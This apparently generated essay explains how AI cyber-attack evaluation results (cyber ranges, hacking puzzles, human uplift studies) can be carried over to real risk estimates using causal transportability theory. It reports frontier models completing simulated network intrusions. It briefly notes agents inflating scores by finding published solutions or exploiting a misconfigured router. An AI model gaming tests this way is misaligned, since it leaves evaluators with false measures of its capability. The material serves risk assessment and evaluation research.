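# From laboratory AI evaluations to real attacks: when test results carry over

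## What a test measures and what a risk model needs

AI evaluations are controlled tests of what an artificial intelligence system can do. AI developers and government institutes use them partly to learn whether general-purpose models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) can carry out attacks or help people do so. Most of this work concerns cyber attacks and the misuse of biology. The results inform decisions about releasing models. In 2025, several companies added safeguards (measures that refuse, detect or block harmful use) after tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

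Each test produces an evaluation score, such as the share of runs in which a model completes a simulated attack. People who make decisions about risk want to know how likely a real attempt is to succeed in the field, with actual attackers, targets, defences and deadlines, and how much the AI system adds to that likelihood. They can't read this directly off the score, because the test wasn't run in the field.

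### The kinds of test

Question sets are the least expensive kind of test and take little time to run. Evaluators give a model a fixed list of written questions, often multiple-choice, and count how many it gets right. The method works for biology as well as for hacking, but it measures knowledge rather than the ability to act. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) reviewed two dozen tests to find ones on which to base estimates of cyber risk. They discarded most of them, often because the tests consisted of multiple-choice questions, which they considered unrealistic.

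Isolated hacking puzzles come closer to testing what a model can do. In a "capture the flag" challenge, evaluators hide a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Cybench, which Murray and colleagues kept, contains 40 such tasks and rates their difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. They also kept BountyBench, which contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. Scores on puzzles have risen fast. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, has a set of expert-level puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But a puzzle tests one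 skill at a time, while a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring among the reasons the institute began to build something larger.

AISI built cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which evaluators can test attacks without touching real systems. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. The full attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The model works alone over several separate runs, within a limit of up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and the evaluators record how far each run gets. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview completed the full attack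 in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all runs. By December 2026, the institute had a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, tested without their cyber safeguards, solved the range in every completed run. The median run of the faster model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

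Human studies measure what people can do with an AI system, rather than what the model can do alone. Researchers give participants a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task and randomly assign them to work with either an AI system or ordinary resources such as a search engine. The difference between the groups' results estimates uplift, which is how much access to the AI system changes what a person can achieve. These studies are slower and more expensive than automated tests because each data point requires a person's working time, and a new model may be released before the study of the old one is finished.

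### The four factors of a risk model

Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, break down the yearly damage from one type of attack into four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Quantities like these are harm parameters, and multiplying them gives the total damage. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, one attempt in 50 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 2,000 attempts, 40 successes and $20 million of damage a year. Doubling any one factor doubles the total.

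Murray and colleagues break the probability of success down further by dividing an attack into steps. They use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions under 14 objectives, such as gaining initial access or moving through the network. They assume that an attack succeeds only if every required step does. If an attack has seven steps, each with a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, its overall chance is about 48%. If one of the seven has only a 10% chance, the overall chance is at most 10%, however good the attacker is at the other six.

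To find what AI adds, they estimate the factors twice. They first estimate a baseline in which attackers get negligible help from AI, using incident statistics, case studies and expert review. Experts then estimate the same factors for attackers who have a model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench. AI could change every factor. For example, less skilled people may take up crime, and a group may launch more attempts with the same staff or go after bigger victims. Across nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states, no single factor accounted for most of the estimated increase in risk, though they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

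AI risk modeling is a young field with only a small number of foundational publications, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop. Some analysts use bands that span orders of magnitude instead of precise probabilities, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes. In either format, a success rate from a cyber range most directly informs the estimate of how likely an attempt is to succeed. Analysts have to estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage mostly from other evidence.

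### From six runs in ten to a criminal group

Suppose a model completes a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs. An analyst needs one harm parameter, the probability that a criminal group with access to this model succeeds in an attempt against a mid-sized company. Can she use the test's success rate, 0.6, as her estimate?

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the model's long-run success rate on the same cyber range extends from about 31% to about 83%. Even if AISI had made ten thousand runs and fixed the rate at almost exactly 60%, an analyst would still have to consider how the test differs from the attack she has in mind. The list below gives such differences for The Last Ones, without yet judging which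 ones matter.

| | Simulated attack | Attack in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A model alone, with a goal that evaluators set | A group that picks its own goals and may direct, correct or ignore the model |
| Access to the model | Access for official testing | A public version with safeguards, or a model that anyone can download and modify |
| Budget | Up to 100 million tokens per run | Whatever the group can afford in money and time |
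| Starting point | Already inside the network | Often outside it |
| Network | Small, with vulnerabilities that experts arranged in a chain | Any size, with an unknown layout and perhaps no complete route through it |
| Defence | No active defenders or defensive tools | Anything from neglect to round-the-clock monitoring |
| Cost of setting off an alert | None | Possible loss of access, or arrest |
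| Success | Completion of the last step | A ransom, or data worth selling |
| Date | Spring 2026 | The period of the forecast, with other models and other software updates |

A harder range still lacks some features of real networks, though fewer than an easier one. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but Help Net Security points out that it has no security staff responding to incidents, no real users and no cloud services for managing logins.

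### Internal, construct and external validity

Social scientists use the term internal validity for the extent to which a conclusion is true of the study itself. In an experiment, it means that the treatment caused the observed difference, rather than chance or a flaw in the design. For an AI test, the corresponding worry is that the model got its score in a way the designers did not intend. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the records of test runs. Some agents found the solutions to hacking challenges in online blogs, which inflates the score. In other tests, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures, which deflates the score. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the model reach protected internal services without first compromising the outer machines.

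A model may also have been trained on the test material. OpenAI had this concern when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known vulnerabilities. The company then built a new version of the test from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *path to astra*.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the concept people use to describe its result. For example, security specialists call a system "hardened" when its defences have been strengthened. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had taken over Zero Energy, which news coverage also described as hardened. These results do not necessarily conflict,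 because the testers may have built quite different defences and given the model different resources, which readers cannot determine from the word "hardened" alone.

External validity is the extent to which a study's conclusion holds outside the conditions of the study. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, relate it to internal and construct validity. They write a causal claim as "α causes β in γ", where α is the cause, β the effect and γ the surrounding conditions. In their invented example, a laboratory sends postcards to people summoned for jury service in Riverside County, California. Half receive a plain reminder, and half receive a warning that absence can lead to a fine or imprisonment. Turnout is 10% higher with the warning, and because the laboratory assigned the postcards at random, the experiment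 has internal validity. But the warning postcard also had a longer text. If the extra length raised turnout, then the claim "enforcement messages cause juror turnout" has the wrong α and lacks construct validity. When the laboratory repeats the experiment in more affluent Orange County, it finds no effect, so the claim, which was stated without conditions, was also wrong about γ.

Whether a problem concerns internal or external validity depends on what the test is claimed to measure. Kirgis and colleagues treat the step from score to capability as a matter of internal validity, which therefore includes much of what Esterling and colleagues would call construct validity. They give the example of a tight token limit that stops an agent early. If the test is meant to measure a model's general capacity for cyber attacks, the limit makes the measurement wrong, which is an internal problem. If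 it is meant to measure only this model with this budget, the measurement is right, and the limit becomes an external problem when someone applies the result to an attacker with more money. It therefore helps to state the full claim before arguing about it. In the schematic case, the claim is that this model, with this software around it and 100 million tokens, completes this simulated attack about 60% of the time.

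### Generalizing and transporting

*External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021) separates two kinds of inference that people often confuse. Generalizability concerns inferences from a sample to the population it came from, while transportability concerns inferences to a different population that does not include the sample.

The analyst generalizes when she infers from ten runs what the model would do in the next thousand runs on the same range. More runs improve that inference, and the confidence interval shows by how much. She would also be generalizing if AISI had drawn a hundred networks at random from all mid-sized companies in Britain, copied them and tested the model on the copies. But no one has done that, and The Last Ones was designed by experts, so repeated runs on it don't make it a sample of company networks. Applying the test result to the criminal group and its victim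 is called transport, and it requires knowing how the two settings differ. Under certain conditions, causal theory supplies a formula for transporting the result.

Findley and colleagues regard transport as the harder of the two, and they sort possible differences into mechanisms, settings, treatments, outcomes, units and time. Social scientists, like AI testers, find this difficult. In a sample of more than 1,000 social science articles, Findley and colleagues found that about 65% mentioned external validity but very few had a section devoted to it.

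### Acting alone and helping a person

There is one more gap in the schematic case, and better networks or larger samples would not close it. The 6 in 10 is an autonomous success rate, the share of runs in which the model reaches the goal by itself. Uplift is a causal effect, so it takes two numbers to state it. Write p₁ for the probability that a given group succeeds when it has the model and p₀ for the probability that the same group succeeds when it does not:

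uplift in success probability = p₁ − p₀

No one can observe the same attempt both with and without the model, which is why researchers compare randomly assigned groups.

The autonomous rate does not determine this difference. If a model succeeds alone in 60% of attempts against some network, beginners with a p₀ of 1% could gain up to 59 percentage points by handing it the whole job, without learning anything. Experts who already succeed 60% of the time might gain nothing in success probability, but they might save so much labour that they attempt far more attacks. That increase would appear in a different factor of the risk model. People can also change what the model achieves, since a skilled operator may rescue a failing run and an unskilled one may interrupt a run that was going well.

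A model with a low autonomous success rate may still give a human attacker large uplift. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview never completed "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the sections made up of ordinary IT systems. Someone who could do those sections by hand might have found the model useful for everything after them, but the test was not designed to measure that.

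A risk model uses p₁ to estimate the total damage and p₁ − p₀ to estimate the part that AI causes, so the second estimate depends on the choice of p₀. Murray and colleagues compare against attackers with practically no help from AI, whereas a company about to release a new model may care more about how much it would help attackers beyond the models they can already use. AISI's tests on Zero Energy provide neither p₁ nor p₀ for a human attacker because the institute did not measure how much the models could help one, as Help Net Security notes.

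## When causal theory lets a result carry over

Some differences between a simulated network and a real company's network change a test result and others don't matter, so a list of differences doesn't show whether the result applies to the company. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, developed a method for telling the two kinds apart. They were dissatisfied with a literature on external validity that consisted mostly of "threats", verbal accounts of what can go wrong. They looked for "licensing assumptions", conditions that, if true, would entitle a researcher to apply a result elsewhere. In *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations* (2014), they suggest that such conditions had received so little attention because listing threats makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption gives critics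 something to attack.

The theory concerns the effects of interventions, so it applies most directly to uplift. The question is when an analyst can compute the uplift for a population of attackers from the uplift a randomized study found among its participants.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For example, a graph might include an attacker's skill (Z), access to an AI system (X) and the success of an attempt (Y), with arrows from both skill and access to success. Outside a study, an arrow also runs from skill to access, because experts and novices may take up AI at different rates. The graph doesn't specify how strong these influences are or what mathematical form they take. The analyst makes assumptions by leaving out arrows, since each missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect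 on another. If something unmeasured, such as ambition, affects both access and success, the analyst joins the two with a dashed arc and calls them confounded.

Suppose that access to a model raises novices' chance of success from 10% to 30% and experts' chance from 60% to 65%. Half of the attackers are experts and half are novices, and 80% of the experts use the model but only 20% of the novices do. An observer would see users succeed 58% of the time and non-users 20% of the time, a gap of 38 percentage points. Much of that gap arises because most users are experts, who succeed more often than novices even without the model. If everyone had access instead of no one, the success rate would rise by only 12.5 points.

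Pearl's notation distinguishes these quantities. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people who happen to have x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if an intervention sets X to x for everyone. In the graph, the do-operator deletes all arrows that point into X and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Random assignment has the same effect in practice, because a participant's skill no longer influences whether she gets access. A randomized study therefore measures P(y | do(x)) directly, and the uplift p₁ − p₀ can be written as P(success | do(access)) − P(success | do(no access)).

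### Selection nodes

To compare a study with the field, Pearl and Bareinboim add square nodes labelled S to the graph. An arrow from S to a variable means that the mechanism behind that variable may differ between the two settings. The graph with these selection nodes is a selection diagram. Switching from the study to the field then amounts to changing the value of S to s*. With an asterisk for probabilities in the field, this gives

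P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

Here too, the missing arrows matter most. If S points only at skill, the analyst has assumed that people with equal skill and access have the same chance of success in both settings. An analyst who can't rule out a difference in any variable has to draw an arrow from S to every one, and then the study contributes nothing to an estimate for the field. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that deciding where S points takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal graph, but they consider it necessary to justify any transfer of findings.

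Next, the analyst must check whether the differences that S stands for can still affect the outcome once she takes certain variables into account. She can do this with Pearl's d-separation criterion, which involves examining the paths between two nodes. Knowing skill blocks the path S → skill → success, because once the analyst knows how skilled someone is, knowing which setting the person comes from doesn't help her predict success. Knowing a variable also blocks a path if that variable is a common cause of its two neighbours on the path. A variable at which two arrows meet blocks the path unless the analyst takes it, or one of its effects, into account. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but if someone reveals that at least one coin landed tails, then seeing heads on one coin means the other landed tails.

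Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables Z *S-admissible* if Z and X together block every path between S and Y after the analyst deletes the arrows into X. For any given x, the success rate within each level of Z is then the same in the study and in the field.

### Deriving the transport formula

The formula for the whole population takes four lines. It begins with the definition of the selection node:

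P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

By the ordinary rules of probability, the success rate of a population is the average of the success rates at each skill level, weighted by how common each level is. Here Σ_z stands for the sum over all values z of skill:

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) × P(z | do(x), s*)

Two simplifications are now possible. Because Z is S-admissible, s* drops out of the success rate. And because people had their skill before anyone gave them access, the intervention do(x) has no effect on skill and drops out of the weight:

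= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | s*)

The remaining weight, P(z | s*), is simply the share of people in the field at skill level z, or P*(z). This gives the transport formula:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

The success rates P(y | do(x), z) come from the study, which must therefore report them separately for each skill level. The proportions P*(z) come from the field, where researchers can observe them without experimenting on real attackers.

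Demographers have reweighted averages in this way for over a century. Pearl and Bareinboim added a test of whether the reweighting is justified, and a way to find other formulas when it is not. Both simplifications above use the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. Depending on the graph, the rules allow the analyst to drop an observation, drop an intervention or exchange one for the other. In a complicated graph, she applies them until no term contains both a do-operator and an S. She can then estimate the terms with do-operators from the study and the terms with S from observation of the field. The formula can also reduce the number of variables she has to measure. In one of the 2014 paper's examples, which contains a long chain of variables, two of them need not be measured.

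The same researchers found a necessary and sufficient condition for transport in *Transportability of Causal Effects* (2012) and a complete procedure in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013). If the procedure fails to produce a formula, none exists without further assumptions. By default, the theory allows every variable to modify the effect of every other, so an analyst who is willing to assume that some effects simply add together can sometimes transport a result for which the procedure finds no formula.

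### Novices and experts

In the invented figures above, access to AI raises success by 20 points for novices and by 5 points for experts. Skill is therefore an effect modifier, a variable on which the size of the effect depends. Suppose that 80% of the participants in a randomized study are novices. The study finds an average uplift of

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points

If only 30% of the attackers in the field are novices, and skill is S-admissible, the uplift there is

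0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 points

The study's average uplift is correct for its participants but nearly double the correct figure for the attackers. Novices and experts both gain from access, so any mixture of them gains too, and the direction of the effect carries over even when the mixture is unknown. If both groups gained equally, the average uplift would be the same for any mixture.

It would still matter for the success rate itself. With access to AI, 37% of attempts succeed in the study and 54.5% in the field, because the field has more experts. Moving from the study to the field lowers the uplift but raises the probability of success. Risk models use both quantities, and a single correction factor can't correct both.

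The calculation assumes that AI doesn't change who attacks. Suppose attackers in the field make 30 novice attempts and 70 expert attempts a month before AI arrives, and 45 of these succeed. AI then attracts newcomers, so novices make 105 attempts a month while experts still make 70, and 77 of the 175 succeed. The success rate falls from 45% to 44%, even though every attacker has become more capable and the number of successful attacks has risen by 71%. When X affects Z, as it does here, the weights in the formula have to be P*(z | do(x)), the mixture of skills that results from the intervention.

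Pearl and Bareinboim give a medical example of a Z that depends on X. A trial finds that a drug affects heart disease partly by changing cholesterol. Manufacturers then start selling other products that lower cholesterol, which changes the drug's effect on cholesterol. If this is the only change, and nothing unmeasured influences both cholesterol and the decision to take the drug, researchers don't need a second trial. They can keep the trial's results for each cholesterol level and observe how common each level now is among people who take the drug and people who don't.

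### The same numbers with a different cause

The right formula depends on why the two populations differ, and data alone may not reveal this. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York. The treatment's effect depends on age, which nobody recorded. Researchers did record language skills, which correlate with age but don't influence the treatment's effect, and these skills differ between the two cities.

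If language skills differ between the cities because New Yorkers are older, the effect in New York will differ from the Los Angeles average. If the cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the average applies in New York unchanged, and reweighting by language skills would introduce an error. In this second case both S and age point at language skills, so by the rule about meeting arrows, taking language skills into account opens a path from S through age to the outcome. A New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal language skills are then likely to differ in age.

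An uplift study has the same problem when it records something that is only correlated with skill. Suppose it records job titles, and a smaller share of attackers than of participants have a title in computer security. This may mean that the attackers are less skilled, or only that criminal groups don't give their members job titles. The analyst should reweight the result only in the first case.

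### Where transport fails

Some differences don't stop a result from carrying over. If S points only at X, people in the field differ from people elsewhere only in how often they take up AI. This doesn't change what access would do for any of them, and the study assigned access at random anyway.

A selection node that points directly at the outcome is a much bigger problem. Suppose the study's participants attacked undefended networks, whereas companies in the field have staff who look for intruders. The mechanism that turns skill and access into success differs between the two, so s* can't drop out of P(y | do(x), z, s*), and the study's success rates don't apply to the field. If nothing unmeasured influences both access and success, researchers can still estimate the effect by observing the field alone, but the study then contributes nothing. If something unmeasured, such as ambition, does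 influence both, even combining the study with passive observation of the field can't determine the effect. Pearl and Bareinboim identify this as the smallest graph in which transport is impossible: X causes Y, the two are confounded, and S points at Y. Proving that transport is impossible requires showing that two models can produce the same available data but imply different effects in the field.

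The remedy is to find out what S stands for. If the settings differ only in how alert the defenders are, and the study recorded alertness and covered various levels of it, the path becomes S → alertness → success. Conditioning on alertness blocks this path, so the analyst can reweight by alertness just as she does by skill.

An unmeasured effect modifier causes an error that is harder to notice. Suppose that persistence matters as well as skill. Half of the novices in the study were persistent and gained 30 points, while the other half gained 10, so the average was 20. Among novice criminals, 90% are persistent, because the others have given up. Novices in the field therefore gain 28 points, and the uplift for the whole population is 11.9 points instead of 9.5. A larger study wouldn't expose the error, because it would only measure the misleading average of 20 more precisely. Pearl and Bareinboim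 present two diagrams that fit the same statistical data, but only one permits transport. Deciding whether a hidden modifier is present therefore depends partly on judgement about the subject.

The formula also requires overlap, meaning that every situation that matters in the field also occurred in the study. A study without experts provides no estimate of P(y | do(x), expert), which has a weight of 70% in the example. An analyst can extend the trend among novices to experts, but only by guessing its shape. Overlap is harder to achieve with more modifiers. Ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of participants in many studies.

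### The version used for clinical trials

Medical statisticians arrived at much the same theory without graphs, using potential outcomes, which are the results one person would have with and without the treatment. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) lists five conditions under which a trial determines the average outcome in another population. In the terms of an uplift study, they are as follows.

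| Condition | Meaning in an uplift study |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Participants who received access show the result that access produces, and taking part has no effect of its own |
| Exchangeable groups within the study | At each skill level, the groups with and without AI would have done equally well under equal conditions |
| Positive chance of each treatment | Participants at every skill level could have landed in either group |
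| Exchangeability between study and field | At each skill level, participants and attackers would on average do equally well with the same access |
| Positive chance of participation | Every skill level present in the field could also appear in the study |

Randomization normally satisfies the two conditions about treatment groups. Consistency can fail if people try harder because researchers are watching them. Statisticians refer to overlap as a positive chance of participation. Exchangeability between study and field plays the same role as S-admissibility, and Dahabreh and colleagues call it a strong and untestable assumption. *Extending inferences from a cluster randomized trial to a target population* (2022) notes that researchers can also derive such conditions from graphs with selection nodes, so the two approaches differ mainly in language.

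A slightly weaker form of exchangeability is enough for uplift. Participants and attackers may differ in their success rates, as long as people of equal skill gain equally from access. The analyst can then transport p₁ − p₀, the amount AI adds to the success rate, even though she can't transport p₁, the total success rate with AI.

Dahabreh and colleagues describe three ways to do the calculation. The first is to fit a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the participants' characteristics, and apply it to people in the field. The second is to weight the participants so that, as a group, they resemble people in the field. In the example, each novice would count as 0.375 of a person (0.3 ÷ 0.8) and each expert as 3.5 (0.7 ÷ 0.2). In 2010, Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart used weights of this kind for an HIV trial. The third is to combine the two in a "doubly robust" method, which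 in large samples gives the right answer if either the model of outcomes or the model of participation is correct.

Heavy weights make an estimate less precise. Suppose the study has 100 participants, 80 novices and 20 experts, and half of each group receives access. With the success rates assumed above, the 95% margin of error for the participants' average uplift is about 16 points, just small enough to distinguish an uplift of 17 points from zero. For the field, the estimate is 9.5 points and the margin is about 30, because the 20 experts now receive most of the weight. A study large enough to detect an average uplift among its participants can therefore be much too small to detect one in the field.

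Dahabreh and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data in which the true effect averaged 1 and people who benefited more were also more likely to join the trial. In a trial of 200 people from a group of 2,000, the unadjusted result overestimated the effect for those who stayed out by about 0.77. The adjusted estimates were almost unbiased, but the ones that used only weights varied far more across simulated trials than the ones based on a model of outcomes.

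They then turned to a real trial of heart surgery. Of 2,099 eligible patients, 780 agreed to be randomly assigned to medical therapy with or without surgery, and 1,319 declined. Among participants, surgery reduced the risk of dying within ten years by an estimated 3.0 percentage points. For those who had declined, the adjusted estimates ranged from 1.3 to 1.9 points. All the confidence intervals included zero. The adjustment changed little because the two groups were similar, and everyone in both groups had met the trial's entry criteria. Criminals would be a much harder case, since few would be eligible for an uplift study or volunteer for one.

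Researchers can test whether a statistical method still works when the population changes. In *Testing Generalizability in Causal Inference*, De Vassimon Manela, Yang and Evans (2024) generate artificial data, partly based on real data, for two populations. They fit a model in one population and check whether it recovers the effect in the other, which they know because they built it in. The procedure assumes that people with the same characteristics respond in the same way in both populations, so it can expose a poor estimation method but provides no evidence about whether there is an unmeasured modifier.

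Statisticians address that problem with sensitivity analysis, in which they assume that exchangeability is false to a stated degree and recompute the result. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) and *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) develop methods for doing this. In the example, if each group's true uplift in the field may differ from the study's figure by up to 5 points, the uplift for the population lies between 4.5 and 14.5 points. For it to be zero, the study's figures would have to be too high by 9.5 points on average across the attackers.

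### Formulas without data, and bounds

Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect transportable if complete knowledge of the relevant probabilities would determine it. An effect can therefore be transportable under the analyst's assumptions even if nobody has the data to calculate it. The study may have published only its average of 17 points, without separate results for novices and experts, and there is no census of attackers to provide P*(z). If the analyst believes only that between 20% and 60% of attackers are novices, the formula gives an uplift between 8 and 14 points.

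Knowing the proportions of several characteristics may also not be enough. Breen and Pan (2026), in *Bringing External Validity into Sociological Research*, point out that researchers often know the distribution of each characteristic in the target population, or only its average, but not how the characteristics combine. Suppose researchers have now measured persistence, and the analyst knows that 30% of attackers are novices and half of all attackers are persistent. Persistent novices, who gain most from AI, could make up anywhere from 0% to 30% of attackers. The uplift could therefore be anywhere from 6.5 to 12.5 points, even if persistence makes no difference to experts.

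Sometimes the assumptions allow more than one answer, and more data of the same kind wouldn't settle which is right. The theory of partial transportability deals with the range of answers that remain possible. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls a probability partially transportable if it lies within a single interval, narrower than 0 to 1, in every model consistent with the diagram and the data. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) constructs such intervals by breaking the quantity into factors, filling in those that the available studies determine and putting bounds on the rest.

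Suppose the uplift study included no experts. Novices with access to AI succeed 30% of the time and make up 30% of the attackers, which contributes 9 points to the overall success rate. Experts make up the other 70%, and their success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall rate with AI therefore lies between 9% and 79%. This interval is valid but too wide to be much use, and adding more novices to the study would not narrow it.

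For the uplift, the interval is even wider, from −64 to 76 points, because AI might in principle ruin the experts' work or perfect it. Extra assumptions narrow this interval. If AI doesn't make experts worse on average, the uplift is at least 6 points. If experts also gain no more than novices do, it is at most 20. The upper limit depends on this last assumption, which an analyst may well doubt, since experts could be better at directing a model and noticing its mistakes.

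A second study could replace the assumption. If one team tests novices and another tests experts under comparable conditions, their results together cover the whole population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) mention a more general result, that several studies combined can determine an effect in a new setting even when no single study can.

For some decisions, the most useful part of the interval is its worst-case end. Bareinboim, Bellot and Jalaldoust, in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, compute it for a program that recognizes coloured handwritten digits. Colour and digit are strongly correlated in the original images, but nobody knows how they are related in the images the program will have to classify. The researchers search all models that fit the causal graph and the original data for the one in which the program makes the most errors. They then retrain the program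 on images generated from that model and repeat the search. After three rounds, the program no longer used colour, and its worst-case performance was the best theoretically possible.

### Population, treatment, outcome and context

Reweighting by skill deals with only one kind of difference. Breen and Pan use four categories, which the political scientists Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman call X-validity (population), T-validity (treatment), Y-validity (outcome) and C-validity (context).

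The example of novices and experts is about the population. Both groups took part in the study, so researchers can apply the formula by changing only their proportions. A feature of the context, however, is usually the same for every participant. If everyone attacks the same network, researchers can't learn how uplift depends on the network, however many people take part. They can prevent this lack of overlap by assigning participants at random to weakly and strongly defended networks. They can then estimate the uplift for each and reweight by the proportions in the field. Breen and Pan also cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's argument that causal estimates often depend on a wider context that the model doesn't specify, in which case the analyst may not know what to vary.

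The transport formula applies only if the treatment x and the outcome y mean the same things in the study and in the field. If participants used one AI system and attackers have another, do(x) refers to two different interventions, and changing the proportions of novices and experts doesn't make them the same. The same problem arises when the study measures success on a harmless substitute for the real task. Breen and Pan give the example of a survey that asks people whether they intend to go to college, when the researchers want to know whether they will go. To carry the result over, an analyst needs evidence about how the two systems or the two outcomes are related, and an uplift study that used only one system and one outcome doesn't provide it.

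AI studies are prone to all four kinds of difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against convenience samples, short artificial tasks, settings unlike those where people will use the system, and AI systems that are loosely described or change quickly. It recommends that each study specify the population, task, organizational setting and version of the AI system to which its findings should apply, and what further evidence would be needed to apply them more widely.

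## The case for modelling each difference explicitly

An analyst with a success rate from a cyber range needs a way to turn it into a probability of success in real attacks. On the strictest view, she may use the rate only through an explicit causal model that states how the test differs from real attacks, which differences affect success, and by how much. Where she doesn't know the size of an effect, she reports a range of values.

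The main argument for this view is that one score fits many incompatible conclusions. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, illustrates this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Until that date, the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined later. Similarly, six successes in ten runs on a cyber range fit both "this model takes over company networks 60% of the time" and "this model takes over 60% of small networks in which experts have arranged a chain of flaws and nobody is watching". To choose between them, the analyst has to know whether watching makes a difference, which is a question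 about causes.

An analyst who puts 0.6 straight into a risk model is therefore also making an assumption, either that none of the differences matter or that they cancel out. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that even treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what capability is, and they show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), claims about the probability of future performance require substantive assumptions that connect the test data to future use. *From More to Better* (2026) makes a similar point about companies that test products on simulated customers, and recommends that they state and scrutinize such assumptions.

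### A selection diagram for an attack test

A diagram describes one kind of attack, so the analyst has to choose a scenario before drawing it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. In the scenario here, a criminal group breaks into a mid-sized company's network and then leaves the rest of the attack to an AI model.

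The outcome is success, meaning the attack reaches its last step. Five other variables have arrows to it: the attacker's skill, access to the model, the budget of computing power and time, the starting position, and the target's defences. Some also influence others. Skill has arrows to model access and starting position, because a capable group is more likely to be able to run a powerful model without safeguards and more likely to get inside. Budget has an arrow to model access, because powerful models cost money to run. Defences have an arrow to starting position, because a well-protected company is harder to enter.

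The evaluators who ran The Last Ones fixed all five variables, whereas all five vary in the field, so each gets a selection node.

No such arrow points to success itself, and this is the strongest assumption in the diagram. It means that an attack on a real company would succeed exactly as often as an attack on the range if the five variables had the same values in both. How plausible that is depends on what "defences" covers. If it covers only whether someone monitors the network, then the analyst also assumes that the network's size, its layout and the existence of a workable route make no difference, which is hard to believe. She can give each of these its own node, but then she needs success rates for its different values. The missing arrow is a form of exchangeability between study and field. Researchers can't confirm exchangeability from the data, whereas they can in principle check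 overlap, according to *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*.

Evaluators can measure more of the success rates by deliberately varying the test conditions. *RangeFactory* (2026) presents a benchmark of 287 attack chains, each built into four matched networks, for a total of 1,148 ranges. Each chain has three successive targets, and the evaluators record how many a model reaches. Because the shorter attacks are the opening parts of the longer ones, a harder entry point can't explain a lower success rate at greater depth. The evaluators also varied how much information the model received about its task. But every run had the same limit of 300 turns and one hour, so an analyst can learn from the results how success depends on depth and information, but not on budget.

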